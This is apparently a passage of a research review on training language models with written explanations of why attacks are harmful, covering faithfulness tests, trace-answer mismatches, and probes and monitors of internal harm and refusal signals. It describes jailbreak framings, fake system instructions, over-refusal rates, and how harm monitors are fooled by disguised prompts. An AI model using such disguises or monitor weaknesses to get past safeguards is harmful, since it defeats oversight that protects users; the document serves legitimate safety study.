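Training a second searcher, rewarded for finding harmless requests that the student refuses, would strengthen the test further. A student that had only become more likely to refuse might resist the attacker, but the second searcher would soon find harmless requests from screenwriters, historians and worried freelancers that it refused. If the student understood the threats, both the attacker and the second searcher should struggle to find failures.

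## Whether the content of the explanation matters

Models can resist new attacks without any explanation training, so resistance alone can't show that a student model uses the explanations it learned. A more direct test is to change the explanations and see what else changes. Researchers can give the student wrong or irrelevant explanations during training, or they can wait until after training and edit the student's own explanation before it answers. These two tests can give different results. A student might need true explanations to learn from but ignore the ones it writes itself. It might also learn equally well from nonsense and still base its answers on whatever explanation it writes.

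### Training on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the correct path. For a second group of models, they shuffled the traces so that each maze kept its correct path but was paired with a well-formed trace from a different maze.

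Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Models trained with the right traces solved 79.9%, and models trained with another maze's traces solved 83.3%. In a different type of maze, which could contain loops, models trained with another maze's traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for models trained with the right traces.

The two-part loss given earlier helps explain how this is possible. If the trace *r* has nothing to do with the prompt *x*, a model can do no better on −log *p*(*r* | *x*) than to write a typical trace. It can still lower −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) by working out the path *y* from the maze itself. Writing the trace gives it more computation before it answers, which may explain the benefit. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency is what matters. As they increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached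 100%. Presumably a model can learn to use traces that are always relevant, or to ignore traces that never are, but a mixture misleads it.

The results differ in mathematics. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 reasoning traces that they had damaged in various ways.

| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
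|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Leading to a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. But digits are content, and replacing all of them ruined the model. Replacing steps with steps from other problems also changes the content at least as much as the structure. The small differences are unreliable too. Most of the 3.2-point drop from training on wrong answers comes from three problems on a test with only 30. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also be sound until its one mistake. A safer reading is that models can learn from traces with scattered errors but not from traces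 whose steps don't follow from one another.

This may be why foreign material hurt in mathematics and helped in mazes. The maze models were trained on coherent searches, each of one other maze, whereas the Qwen model was trained on jumbled steps from many problems. The Qwen model could also solve more than half of the test problems before this training, so it had an existing ability that bad examples could damage.

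### Why attacks may be different

Every answer in AdvSafe's training data is a refusal, whereas the correct path through a maze depends on the maze. If the explanations were shuffled among the attacks, each would still lead to the correct verdict. A student trained on them could then achieve a low attack success rate while explaining the wrong crime, so testing it only on attacks might easily make the content of the explanations seem irrelevant.

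Other differences point the opposite way. A maze trace is a string of unfamiliar symbols to a model trained from scratch, but a pretrained student already knows a good deal about fraud. A true explanation might therefore call up relevant knowledge, and a false one the wrong knowledge. Swapped explanations are also seldom completely wrong, because an explanation of one fraud partly fits another.

There seems to be no published safety experiment that shuffles explanations among attacks or makes them deliberately wrong, though one may exist. *STAR-S* (2026) begins some of its traces with flawed reasoning, but the model then has to reflect on the safety rules and recover, so the traces still teach sound reasoning.

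The missing experiment would be easy to run on AdvSafe's data. One student could train on the fraud-manual request with an explanation about a film script that hides instructions for a weapon, so that only the harm is wrong. A second could train on the same request with an explanation about fraud hidden in a role-play game, where the disguise is wrong instead. A control student would get the original explanation. All three would also train on harmless look-alikes with correct explanations, and the tester would compare their *d′* on new attacks and new look-alikes. If the student given the wrong harms did clearly worse than the other two, that would be good evidence that students learn from what the explanation says about the harm.

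### Changing the style, length and detail of explanations

The most closely related safety experiments vary how explanations are written. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. The table shows attack success averaged over plain requests and two kinds of attack.

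| Reasoning in the training examples | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3 14B | DeepSeek 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's usual reasoning | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructed not to waver | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Short reasoning by GPT-4o | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o's check against eight fixed kinds of harm | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
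| None, only a fixed refusal | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

Short reasoning and a checklist that was the same for every request both worked about as well as long reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that a student needs a thorough analysis of each attack. The last row is harder to interpret, because bare refusals did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, as in AdvSafe, yet gave Qwen3 its best result. Results also varied by model when Lee and colleagues removed the safety reasoning from their own training data, which made two DeepSeek models much less safe and a very small Qwen model slightly safer.

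One result in the same paper does suggest that content matters. DeepSeek-R1's traces often rejected the harmful core of a request but hesitated over its framing, for instance over whether to play the persona that the jailbreak demanded. A safety filter let these wavering traces through because nothing in them was harmful. On the smallest model, removing examples with other faults made no difference, but removing the wavering ones as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%. The examples in both sets had passed the same safety filter, so the reasoning seems to have caused the improvement. (Some jailbreaks probably provoke more wavering than others, though, so the removal may have changed the mix of prompts too.)

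The improved instructions tell DeepSeek-R1 to refuse any request that breaks the rules, even a fictional one, without considering other ways to fulfil it. The resulting reasoning also raised over-refusal in all four models, from 0.7–2.7% with the usual reasoning to 5.3–10.7%.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) makes a tighter comparison by editing the same 256 refusals in different ways. In one version, the explanation names the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"). In the other, it refers only to "this kind of behavior". With the specific explanations, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused 20% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 34% with the generic ones. It also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 4% instead of 3% on AdvBench and 5% instead of 2% on another collection. The implied *d′* rises from 2.3 to 2.6 when calculated with AdvBench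 and stays at about 2.5 with the other collection. Naming the act therefore seems mainly to have made the model less likely to refuse any request, and any improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones is too small to be sure of.

Changing the form of the explanations had a clearer effect. When Kim and Kim deleted the opening apology and refusal but kept the explanation, needless refusals on XSTest fell from 61% to 29% with no change on AdvBench, which raises *d′* from 1.8 to 2.6. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of the explanations brought needless refusals back up to 56%. Cutting each explanation to its first sentence made little difference, so length doesn't account for the effect. Any fixed opening seems to let the model learn a simple habit in which a risky-looking word triggers the opening and the rest follows. AdvSafe may carry the same risk, since its student opened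 one trace almost exactly as the teacher had opened another.

Stronger evidence that content matters comes from research on how AI agents behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set citing affordability and the other loyalty to American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The reasons in the documents must have caused this difference, because nothing else in the training differed.

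The same researchers also expanded five safety rules with either explanations of the values behind them or, as a control, subrules of equal length. A Qwen model trained on the rules alone twisted them to justify harmful conduct 20% of the time. The rate was 12% when the training included the subrules and 2% when it included the values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that demonstrations of good conduct were often insufficient. Training Claude on examples in which an AI passes up a chance to do something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival, reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, misconduct fell to about 3%.

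Both papers train models on reasons given in documents or visible answers, not reasoning traces, and they concern a model's values more than its ability to recognise disguised requests. Their results still make it unlikely that explanations work only through their form. In SInternal, too, the written critiques helped most with disguised and specialised requests.

### Measuring the effect on the answer

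Once a student is trained, the question is whether its explanation affects what it does next. Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the explanation the student wrote and *r*′ a replacement. The effect of the explanation is

*E* = *P*(refuse | *x*, *r*) − *P*(refuse | *x*, *r*′)

The prompt stays the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the explanation.

The result depends heavily on the choice of *r*′. Suppose a student refuses the fraud-manual request 98% of the time after its own explanation. If a tester replaces that explanation with meaningless filler of the same length, the student still refuses 95% of the time, an effect of 3 points. If the replacement instead argues that the monologue is an innocent scene, refusals fall to 30%, an effect of 68 points. The student hardly needs its own explanation to refuse, but a misleading one easily changes its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026), which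 studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, uses neutral filler to separate the content of reasoning from its format.

Explanations of attacks usually end with a stated decision to refuse. A third replacement could keep that decision but describe a weapon instead of a fraud. If the student refuses just as often, its answer may depend on the stated decision rather than on the description of the harm.

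The attack that gave the SInternal models reasoning in favour of complying is close to the second replacement, and its success suggests that a bad argument can override safety training. The subtler versions seem to be untested on explanation-trained students. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that ethical reasoning and refusal occurred together in one reasoning model, but does not test whether removing the ethical reasoning would make the model comply.

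### How faithful reasoning traces are

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that Lanham and colleagues introduced several standard tests of faithfulness in 2023, using Claude models. In a truncation test, the researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same, the missing part wasn't needed. In a corruption test, the researcher inserts a mistake and sees whether the answer changes to match. In a paraphrase test, the researcher rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning. If the answer changes, that counts against faithfulness, because it suggests that the model was relying on particular words.

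None of these is conclusive. A model that gives the right answer after a corrupted step may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning and corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues also found that the influence of reasoning varied widely between tasks. Most later tests use problems with exact answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for instance, corrupts single steps in logic and arithmetic to find where their influence peaks. We can't tell from such results how much a refusal depends on the explanation before it.

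Reasoning models are often unfaithful by these standards. *Mind the GAP* (2026) summarises research by Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned hints about the answer in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used them. *RFEval* (2026) gives models altered reasoning and reports that faithfulness varies widely between models and tasks, and that a model can be accurate without being faithful. It also finds that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness, probably because the reward usually depends on the final answer and not on whether the trace supports it.

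Reinforcement learning raised the share of mazes one model solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. AdvSafe uses only fine-tuning, which trains on the trace and the answer together, so its student models may be less prone to giving correct answers with invalid traces than models whose training ends with rewards for safe answers.

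### Traces and answers that disagree

A trace and an answer can also differ in how safe they are. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave about 41,000 harmful or jailbreak prompts to each of 15 reasoning models. Two judge models scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and a score of 4 or more on any principle counted as unsafe. An unsafe trace followed by a safe answer is a "leak", and a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer is an "escape".

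The average trace scored worse than the average answer in all 15 models, but the largest gap was 0.0278 points. Traces may also give a judge more text to object to. Averages hide the more serious cases, which are uncommon and lie at the extremes.

Counts for three of the smaller models suggest that escapes deserve more attention than the averages imply. On 2,000 prompts from unfamiliar sources, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 336 unsafe traces and 425 unsafe answers, so at least 89 unsafe answers followed a trace that the judges considered safe. Across the three models and two test sets, unsafe answers outnumbered unsafe traces in four of six comparisons.

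Neither kind of mismatch shows that the trace had no influence on the answer. In one leak, a model asked about poisoning food discussed dosage and ways to avoid detection before it refused. That is dangerous if anyone can read the trace, but the model may well have refused because of what it had just written. In one escape, a user asked for "recipes" that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The trace discussed the game's setting and planned categories such as medical supplies and military items, and the answer then included instructions for real explosives. The answer follows quite naturally from the trace. In both, the model failed to see the route to harm, which is that instructions from a game can work in real life. To find out whether the trace caused the answer, someone would have to replace the trace and see whether the answer changed.

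### Accurate explanations written after the verdict

Suppose a student model decides to refuse before it writes anything, then correctly explains the harm. Replacing the explanation wouldn't change the decision, so *E* would be zero. But the explanation needn't be made up. An experienced fraud examiner may reject a claim at a glance and then write an accurate report on what is wrong with it. Noticing the fraud led to both her decision and her report.

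The alternative is that the student first decides to refuse, for whatever reason, and then writes an explanation to justify the verdict. On real attacks, this looks the same as an explanation that depends on the harm. To separate the two, a tester could begin the student's reply to the fraudster-scene request with a refusal and ask for the reason. A student whose explanations depend on the harm should say that it can find none, while one whose explanations depend on the verdict will probably make up a hidden aim. A less intrusive test is to ask the student which changes to the fraud-manual request would alter its verdict, then make those changes and check whether it was right.

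So an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Claude could add two numbers even though it described a different method from the one it used. A low *E* can even be a good sign, because a student that recognises the harm directly from the request relies less on its explanation, and should keep refusing when a tester replaces that explanation with a bad argument.

A high *E* also doesn't prove that a student understands. If a student invents a hidden aim for the fraudster-scene request and refuses because of what it wrote, the explanation fully caused the refusal even though it was false.

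*CRoS* (2026) shows that training for causal influence can make a model worse in other ways. Its method rewards models when their reasoning affects their answers. The rate at which the model gave in to misleading hints from users rose from 10.6% to 21.8%, compared with 13.9% when training rewarded only correct answers. The model also became less willing to decline questions that it couldn't answer, with the rate falling from 70.2% to 64.9% on one test. The paper suggests that a model that relies more on its reasoning also carries more of its errors into the answer. (These were unanswerable questions, not harmful ones.)

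A better test of understanding would give the student a true and a false explanation of each request, including false accusations against the fraudster-scene request and false reassurances about the fraud-manual request. If the student follows both kinds equally, it is relying on the explanation alone, but if it accepts the true explanations and overrules the false ones, it must be checking them against the request.

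## What the model represents internally

A student model that checks an explanation against the request must internally represent what the request would give the user. Researchers can look for this representation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They have found internal signals of harm in many models, but such a signal can reflect the prompt's wording or the model's plan to refuse as easily as a judgment of the danger.

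### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To train a probe for harm, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, records the list *h* at one layer and one token, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*P*(harmful) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Only the probe learns, and the model stays as it was. A simpler method subtracts the average *h* of the harmless prompts from the average *h* of the harmful ones, then measures how far a new prompt lies along the resulting direction.

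If a probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the model's activations differ between the two sets, but the difference it detects may not be harm. If every harmful example mentions a crime, the probe may detect mentions of crime instead, and it will then misjudge the fraudster-scene request, as would a student that learned the same shortcut. The probe also can't show that the model uses the information.

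To test whether a direction *v* matters to the model's answer, a researcher has to change the activations *h*, either by adding α*v* or by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*, and then let the model continue. The direction matters if the answer changes more than it would after a random change of the same size. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recounts that Arditi and colleagues used this standard in 2024 to find a refusal direction, checking that a model stopped refusing once they removed it. The 2026 paper had only correlations to support its own probe, which is the main reason it reports on behaviour rather than mechanisms.

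Klerings and colleagues got more refusals by strengthening a feature for commands, so changing refusals by intervening on a direction doesn't prove that the direction represents harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Before a chat model replies, software wraps the user's message in a template. The template ends with a few tokens that open the model's turn and are the same for every request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The model has read the whole request by both points.

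One study compared two clusters, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered, and checked which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was going to refuse them.

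From these clusters, Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. Adding either direction to harmless requests made models refuse them, so refusals couldn't show how the two differed. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

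| Request | Answer with no change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers as a change of judgment would. It turned a "No" into a "Certainly", so the direction can't simply produce refusals.

The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm is weaker. Adding the direction produced a "No" for the bomb too, which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. The direction probably makes negative words more likely whatever the question, in which case a "No" about the cake can't show whether the model's judgment of the cake changed. A reader raised a related doubt under the researchers' forum post about the paper, and the researchers replied that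 the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting the words of a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. So training can greatly change how a model responds to harm while barely changing this signal, and explanation training might make a model reject more harmful instructions with just as little effect on it. Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did, which fits the earlier suggestion that models develop features for particular dangers rather than one general rule.

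The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activations are more like those for harmful or harmless examples. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion attacks that had worked against a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. They conclude that models' internal understanding of harmfulness is more robust than their decisions to refuse.

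### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, put that conclusion to a much harder test. They start from the observation that an internal harm signal can carry two things. One is a judgment of the request, and the other is the model's plan to refuse it. For a model *m* and prompt *x*, they write the score as

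*s*ₘ(*x*) = *a*ₘ*J*ₘ(*x*) + *b*ₘ*P*ₘ(*x*) + ε

where *J* is the judgment, *P* the plan, *a* and *b* their weights, and ε noise. If the plan dominates, the score is little use as a check on the model, because a disguise that makes the model willing to answer also lowers the score. Nobody can work out *a* and *b* from the score alone, since the model forms its plan from many of the same features of the request that bear on its harm.

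Plain test prompts don't help either, because well-trained models refuse nearly everything harmful and answer nearly everything else. Mishra and colleagues therefore use requests on which models disagree. Take all the requests that exactly one of models A and B refuses. Let π_AB be the probability that A's score ranks a request A refused above one A answered, and π_BA the same for B's score and B's refusals. Their disagreement statistic is

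Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose both scores measure only a property of the request, the same one for each model, and not the model's own decision. If A's score ranks 70% of the pairs in line with A's refusals, B's identical score ranks only 30% in line with B's, because B refused exactly the requests that A answered. Π is then 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each score follows its own model's decision, at, say, 0.75 and 0.70, Π is 0.45. The probability that a model's reply begins with a typical refusal word, which is a nearly pure measure of the model's plan, gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

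A Π of zero is consistent with a very shallow judgment, so the researchers separate judgments that the wording alone supports from those that go beyond the text. The three accounts predict different results.

| Test | Judgment from wording | Plan | Judgment beyond the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement statistic Π | About 0 | Above 0 | About 0 |
| Comparison with classifiers that see only the text | Ties | No prediction | Wins |
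| Comparison with the model's refusals, at the same rate of false alarms | Ties or loses | Can win | Wins |
| Training on more examples labelled for harm | Helps, up to the level of the text classifiers | Hurts | Helps |

The study covers 38 readers, which are methods that turn activations into a harm score, and 15 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. Half of the readers use activations from the end of the request, and half use activations from the end of the template. The readers include Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions, with training sets of different sizes.

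The main test set contains 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, most of them reworded to look like the other kind. Some harmful prompts use slang or misspellings, some add a persuasive justification, and some are wrapped in a jailbreak. The harmless prompts are either ordinary requests wrapped in similar jailbreaks or everyday instructions with a word or two made to sound violent. The activation readers had already separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly on ordinary prompts, so only the reworded set could show differences between the readers.

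The next table gives medians across the models. "Ranking" is the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5. "Caught" is the share of harmful prompts each method flags when it can flag only as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5% of them. The probe and the two text classifiers were trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Ranking | Caught | Π |
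|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% | – |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 23% | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31% | 0.09 |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 0.78 | 44% | 0.42 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% | 0 |

The signal at the end of the request was mostly a judgment, as Zhao and colleagues had said, but not a very good one. In all 15 models, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard. The original learned from only 100 examples of each kind, but giving it 2,000 raised its median only to 0.65.

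The threshold largely explains why this result differs from the success that Zhao and colleagues reported. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using plain harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged more than 70% of the disguised harmful prompts that models had answered, so the signal appeared to survive the disguise. But the probe also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. At its published threshold, Latent Guard on Gemma-3-12B caught 89% of the harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, but it also flagged 79% of the harmless requests wrapped the same way, so it had mostly detected the wrapping.

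At the end of the template, Latent Guard did much better, catching a median of 44% of harmful prompts against 32% for the refusals. The typical gain within a model was smaller, at about 7 points. But Latent Guard's Π of 0.42 is close to that of a pure plan, and other results also suggest that it reads a plan rather than a judgment. Readers designed to detect refusal caught about as many harmful prompts as Latent Guard did. Training a linear probe on more labelled harm should have sharpened a judgment, but it turned the probe's gain of 8 points into a loss of 2.5. Across all 38 readers, every one with a Π of 0.25 or more beat the refusals, and none with a Π of 0.18 or less clearly did.

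A reading that copies the model's decision can still beat that decision, partly because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, a language model judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or refused in different words. The reading, taken before the reply, picks up many of these near-refusals. It may also catch some real failures, since three or four of the twelve flagged replies that the researchers sampled complied outright.

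Both signals went wrong on a harmless prompt asking for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the end of the request, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the false alarm came only at the end of the template, where the reading matched the model's mistaken refusal. When a request for ways to fake business documents was presented as fraud prevention, Gemma explained common techniques. None of the readers shown for this prompt flagged it, and neither did Llama Guard 3.

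Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal at the end of the request is a judgment at the level of wording, in a broad sense. The sentence-embedding classifier relies on a trained language model that represents a good deal about meaning, so a tie with it doesn't mean the larger models only match keywords. The tie didn't hold for harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe ranked harm better than the comparable embedding classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 on average. Such a justification is a form of concealment, and the models' activations evidently contained something about the underlying request that the smaller text model missed.

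The negative result is not final for other reasons too. The study tested fairly simple readers at two positions, so it would miss a judgment spread over many tokens. A plan that all the models shared would also give a Π near zero and look like a judgment. The researchers name findings that would overturn their interpretation, such as a monitor at the end of the request that outperforms refusals once the full replies have been judged properly.

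### Whether models share an account of harm

If attacks with very different wording all affected a model's internal signal of harm in the same way, that would suggest the signal depends on more than wording. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for such an effect in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. For each effective type, they subtracted the activations for the plain prompts from the activations for the same prompts with the jailbreak, then averaged the differences to get a "jailbreak vector".

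The vectors for different attack types were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. When Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector for one type from a model's activations during an attack of another type, many attacks that had worked failed, far more than when they subtracted a random vector. This held even for vectors derived from strings that are meaningless to human readers.

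In three of the four models the researchers studied most closely, the jailbreak vectors also pointed away from a harmfulness direction. They built that direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words, so it is less likely to reflect vocabulary alone. They infer that effective jailbreaks lower a model's perception of harm. However, jailbreaks that lowered it more were not clearly more successful, and removing the harmfulness component from the vectors made them only slightly less similar to each other. Something else the jailbreaks have in common must also matter, perhaps that they weaken the model's plan to refuse.

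Zhao and colleagues found instead that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal strong and suppress refusal directly. Both findings could be right, for different attacks and models. But either result is hard to interpret because readings at the end of a request can depend heavily on the last token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of that token accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. A jailbreak that adds text after the request changes the last token, so it might shift the reading without changing how the model represents the danger. Ball and colleagues repeated their harmfulness analysis with averages over all the tokens, which should reduce this problem. The end-of-request readings do contain other information, since largely the same prompts scored high across models trained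 in the same way, even after adjustment for the last token.

A study from April 2026 found a mechanism that different kinds of harm share, but for producing harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave each weight *W* in a model a score

*I*(*W*) = *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*

where *L* is the model's loss on harmful replies. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make those replies less likely. They then zeroed the most negative weights, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful replies under several jailbreaks. Weights chosen using only malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

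The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of an answer to get them to do so. The models had also become quicker to refuse. Orgad and colleagues applied the method separately to producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm, and the four resulting sets of weights hardly overlapped.

If a model explains harm with different weights from those it uses to detect harm, practice in explaining would not necessarily improve detection. But the method makes such a separation more likely to appear, because it deliberately leaves out weights that matter for general tasks, and these probably include the weights a model uses to work out what a request means. Two abilities could share nearly all the weights they depend on and still have separate sets of specialised weights. So the experiment shows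 that explaining and detecting can be separated, as the earlier behavioural results also suggested, but not how much they normally have in common.

### A rising signal mistaken for comprehension

It is easy to read too much into internal measurements. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hoffend (2025) asked whether Llama-3.1-70B understands harm or only matches keywords. Each test used a harmless request, a harmful one on a related subject without obvious trigger words, and a paraphrase of the harmless one. At each of the model's 80 layers, the score was

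distance(harmless, harmful) − distance(harmless, paraphrase)

where distance means how much the activations for two prompts differ. For ordinary harmful requests, this rose from about 0.002 at the first layer to about 0.35 at the last. Hoffend took the steady rise as evidence of "genuine comprehension".

The score shows that the model represents the harmful request differently from the harmless one, by more than a paraphrase would explain. But the two requests differ in many ways besides harm. In one example, the harmless request is for a loud bang in a theatre production and the harmful one is for a device that could shatter windows in a crowded place, so the device, setting and purpose all differ. Two harmless requests that differed as much, such as one for a stage bang and one for quiet lighting at a wedding, might well produce the same curve. The curve's rise adds little evidence, because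 the activations for any two prompts may move apart as the model gets closer to writing different replies.

For jailbreaks, the score peaked at layer 66 and then fell by about half. Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise the attack and then override that recognition. But in the published example, the supposedly harmless request asks how to break into a car, and the harmful version asks the same thing after a fake system instruction. The score for that pair can only measure the effect of the added instruction.

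Hoffend lists many of the missing controls, including harmless prompts with jailbreak formatting and experiments that change the activations. These controls could have supported the word "comprehension", but the post uses it without them.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what its trainer chose to look for, but newer tools describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

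This reward does not require the description to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training progressed. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the tool to find cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. They checked their findings with independent methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads off concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly because it filters out spurious words. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

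Anthropic has practical reasons for wanting such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models write out less of their reasoning, what they do write becomes a poorer guide to their decisions. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

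Researchers can use these tools to look for an account of the threat in an explanation-trained student before its trace begins. If a tool's description of the student's internal state at the end of the fraud-manual request mentioned fraud instructions hidden in a film, that would be more informative than the same words in the trace, because training never rewarded the student for producing them at that point.

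But the tool that writes the description starts as a copy of the student. If the student has learned a template for explaining attacks, the copy may have it too and fill it in after detecting only "film" and "crime". A tester would need to see whether the fraudster-scene request produced a different description. The half of the tool that turns descriptions back into activations could then provide a stronger check. The tester would edit the description so that the speech no longer contained a working method, insert the resulting activation into the student and see whether the refusal went away.

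### Before and after explanation training

Nobody seems to have made these measurements on the same model before and after explanation training. Shen and colleagues did compare their student at both stages, but they examined only how the words of a single prompt influenced the opening of its trace. The closest work may be *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method that deliberately strengthens the link between a model's harmfulness and refusal directions. How training on explanations affects those directions is still an open question.

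Refusal rates can't show whether a model understands threats or has memorised explanations. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that a model may fail because its representation of harm has deteriorated or because it no longer acts on a sound one, and that these failures need different repairs. Similarly, a model may improve because its representation of harm is better or because it acts more reliably on the one it already had.

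The experiment would start with one model and train three copies on the same attacks. One copy would get the full explanations, one would get bare refusals, and one would get a fixed sentence in place of each explanation. Any fine-tuning alters activations, so a change in the first copy would count as an effect of the explanations only if the other two didn't show it.

The test requests should be matched pairs on the same topic, in disguises that none of the copies had seen. This is a demanding test, since probes' ranking scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on such pairs in work by Schwarz that Mishra and colleagues cite. The two requests in each pair should also end in the same words, so that a probe can't tell them apart by which token comes last.

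For each copy, the tester would train new probes at the end of the request and the end of the template, and compare them with a text classifier trained on the same examples. Reasoning models also need a probe at the end of the trace, since the decision may form while the student is writing it. That probe might only detect that the trace contains the word "harmful", so it needs to be compared with a text classifier that reads the trace.

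| Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusals | Likely effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Separates new pairs better | Separate them better | A better judgment of harm |
| No change | Separate them better and follow the signal more closely | Better use of a judgment the model already had |
| No change | Rise for both members of each pair | More suspicion |
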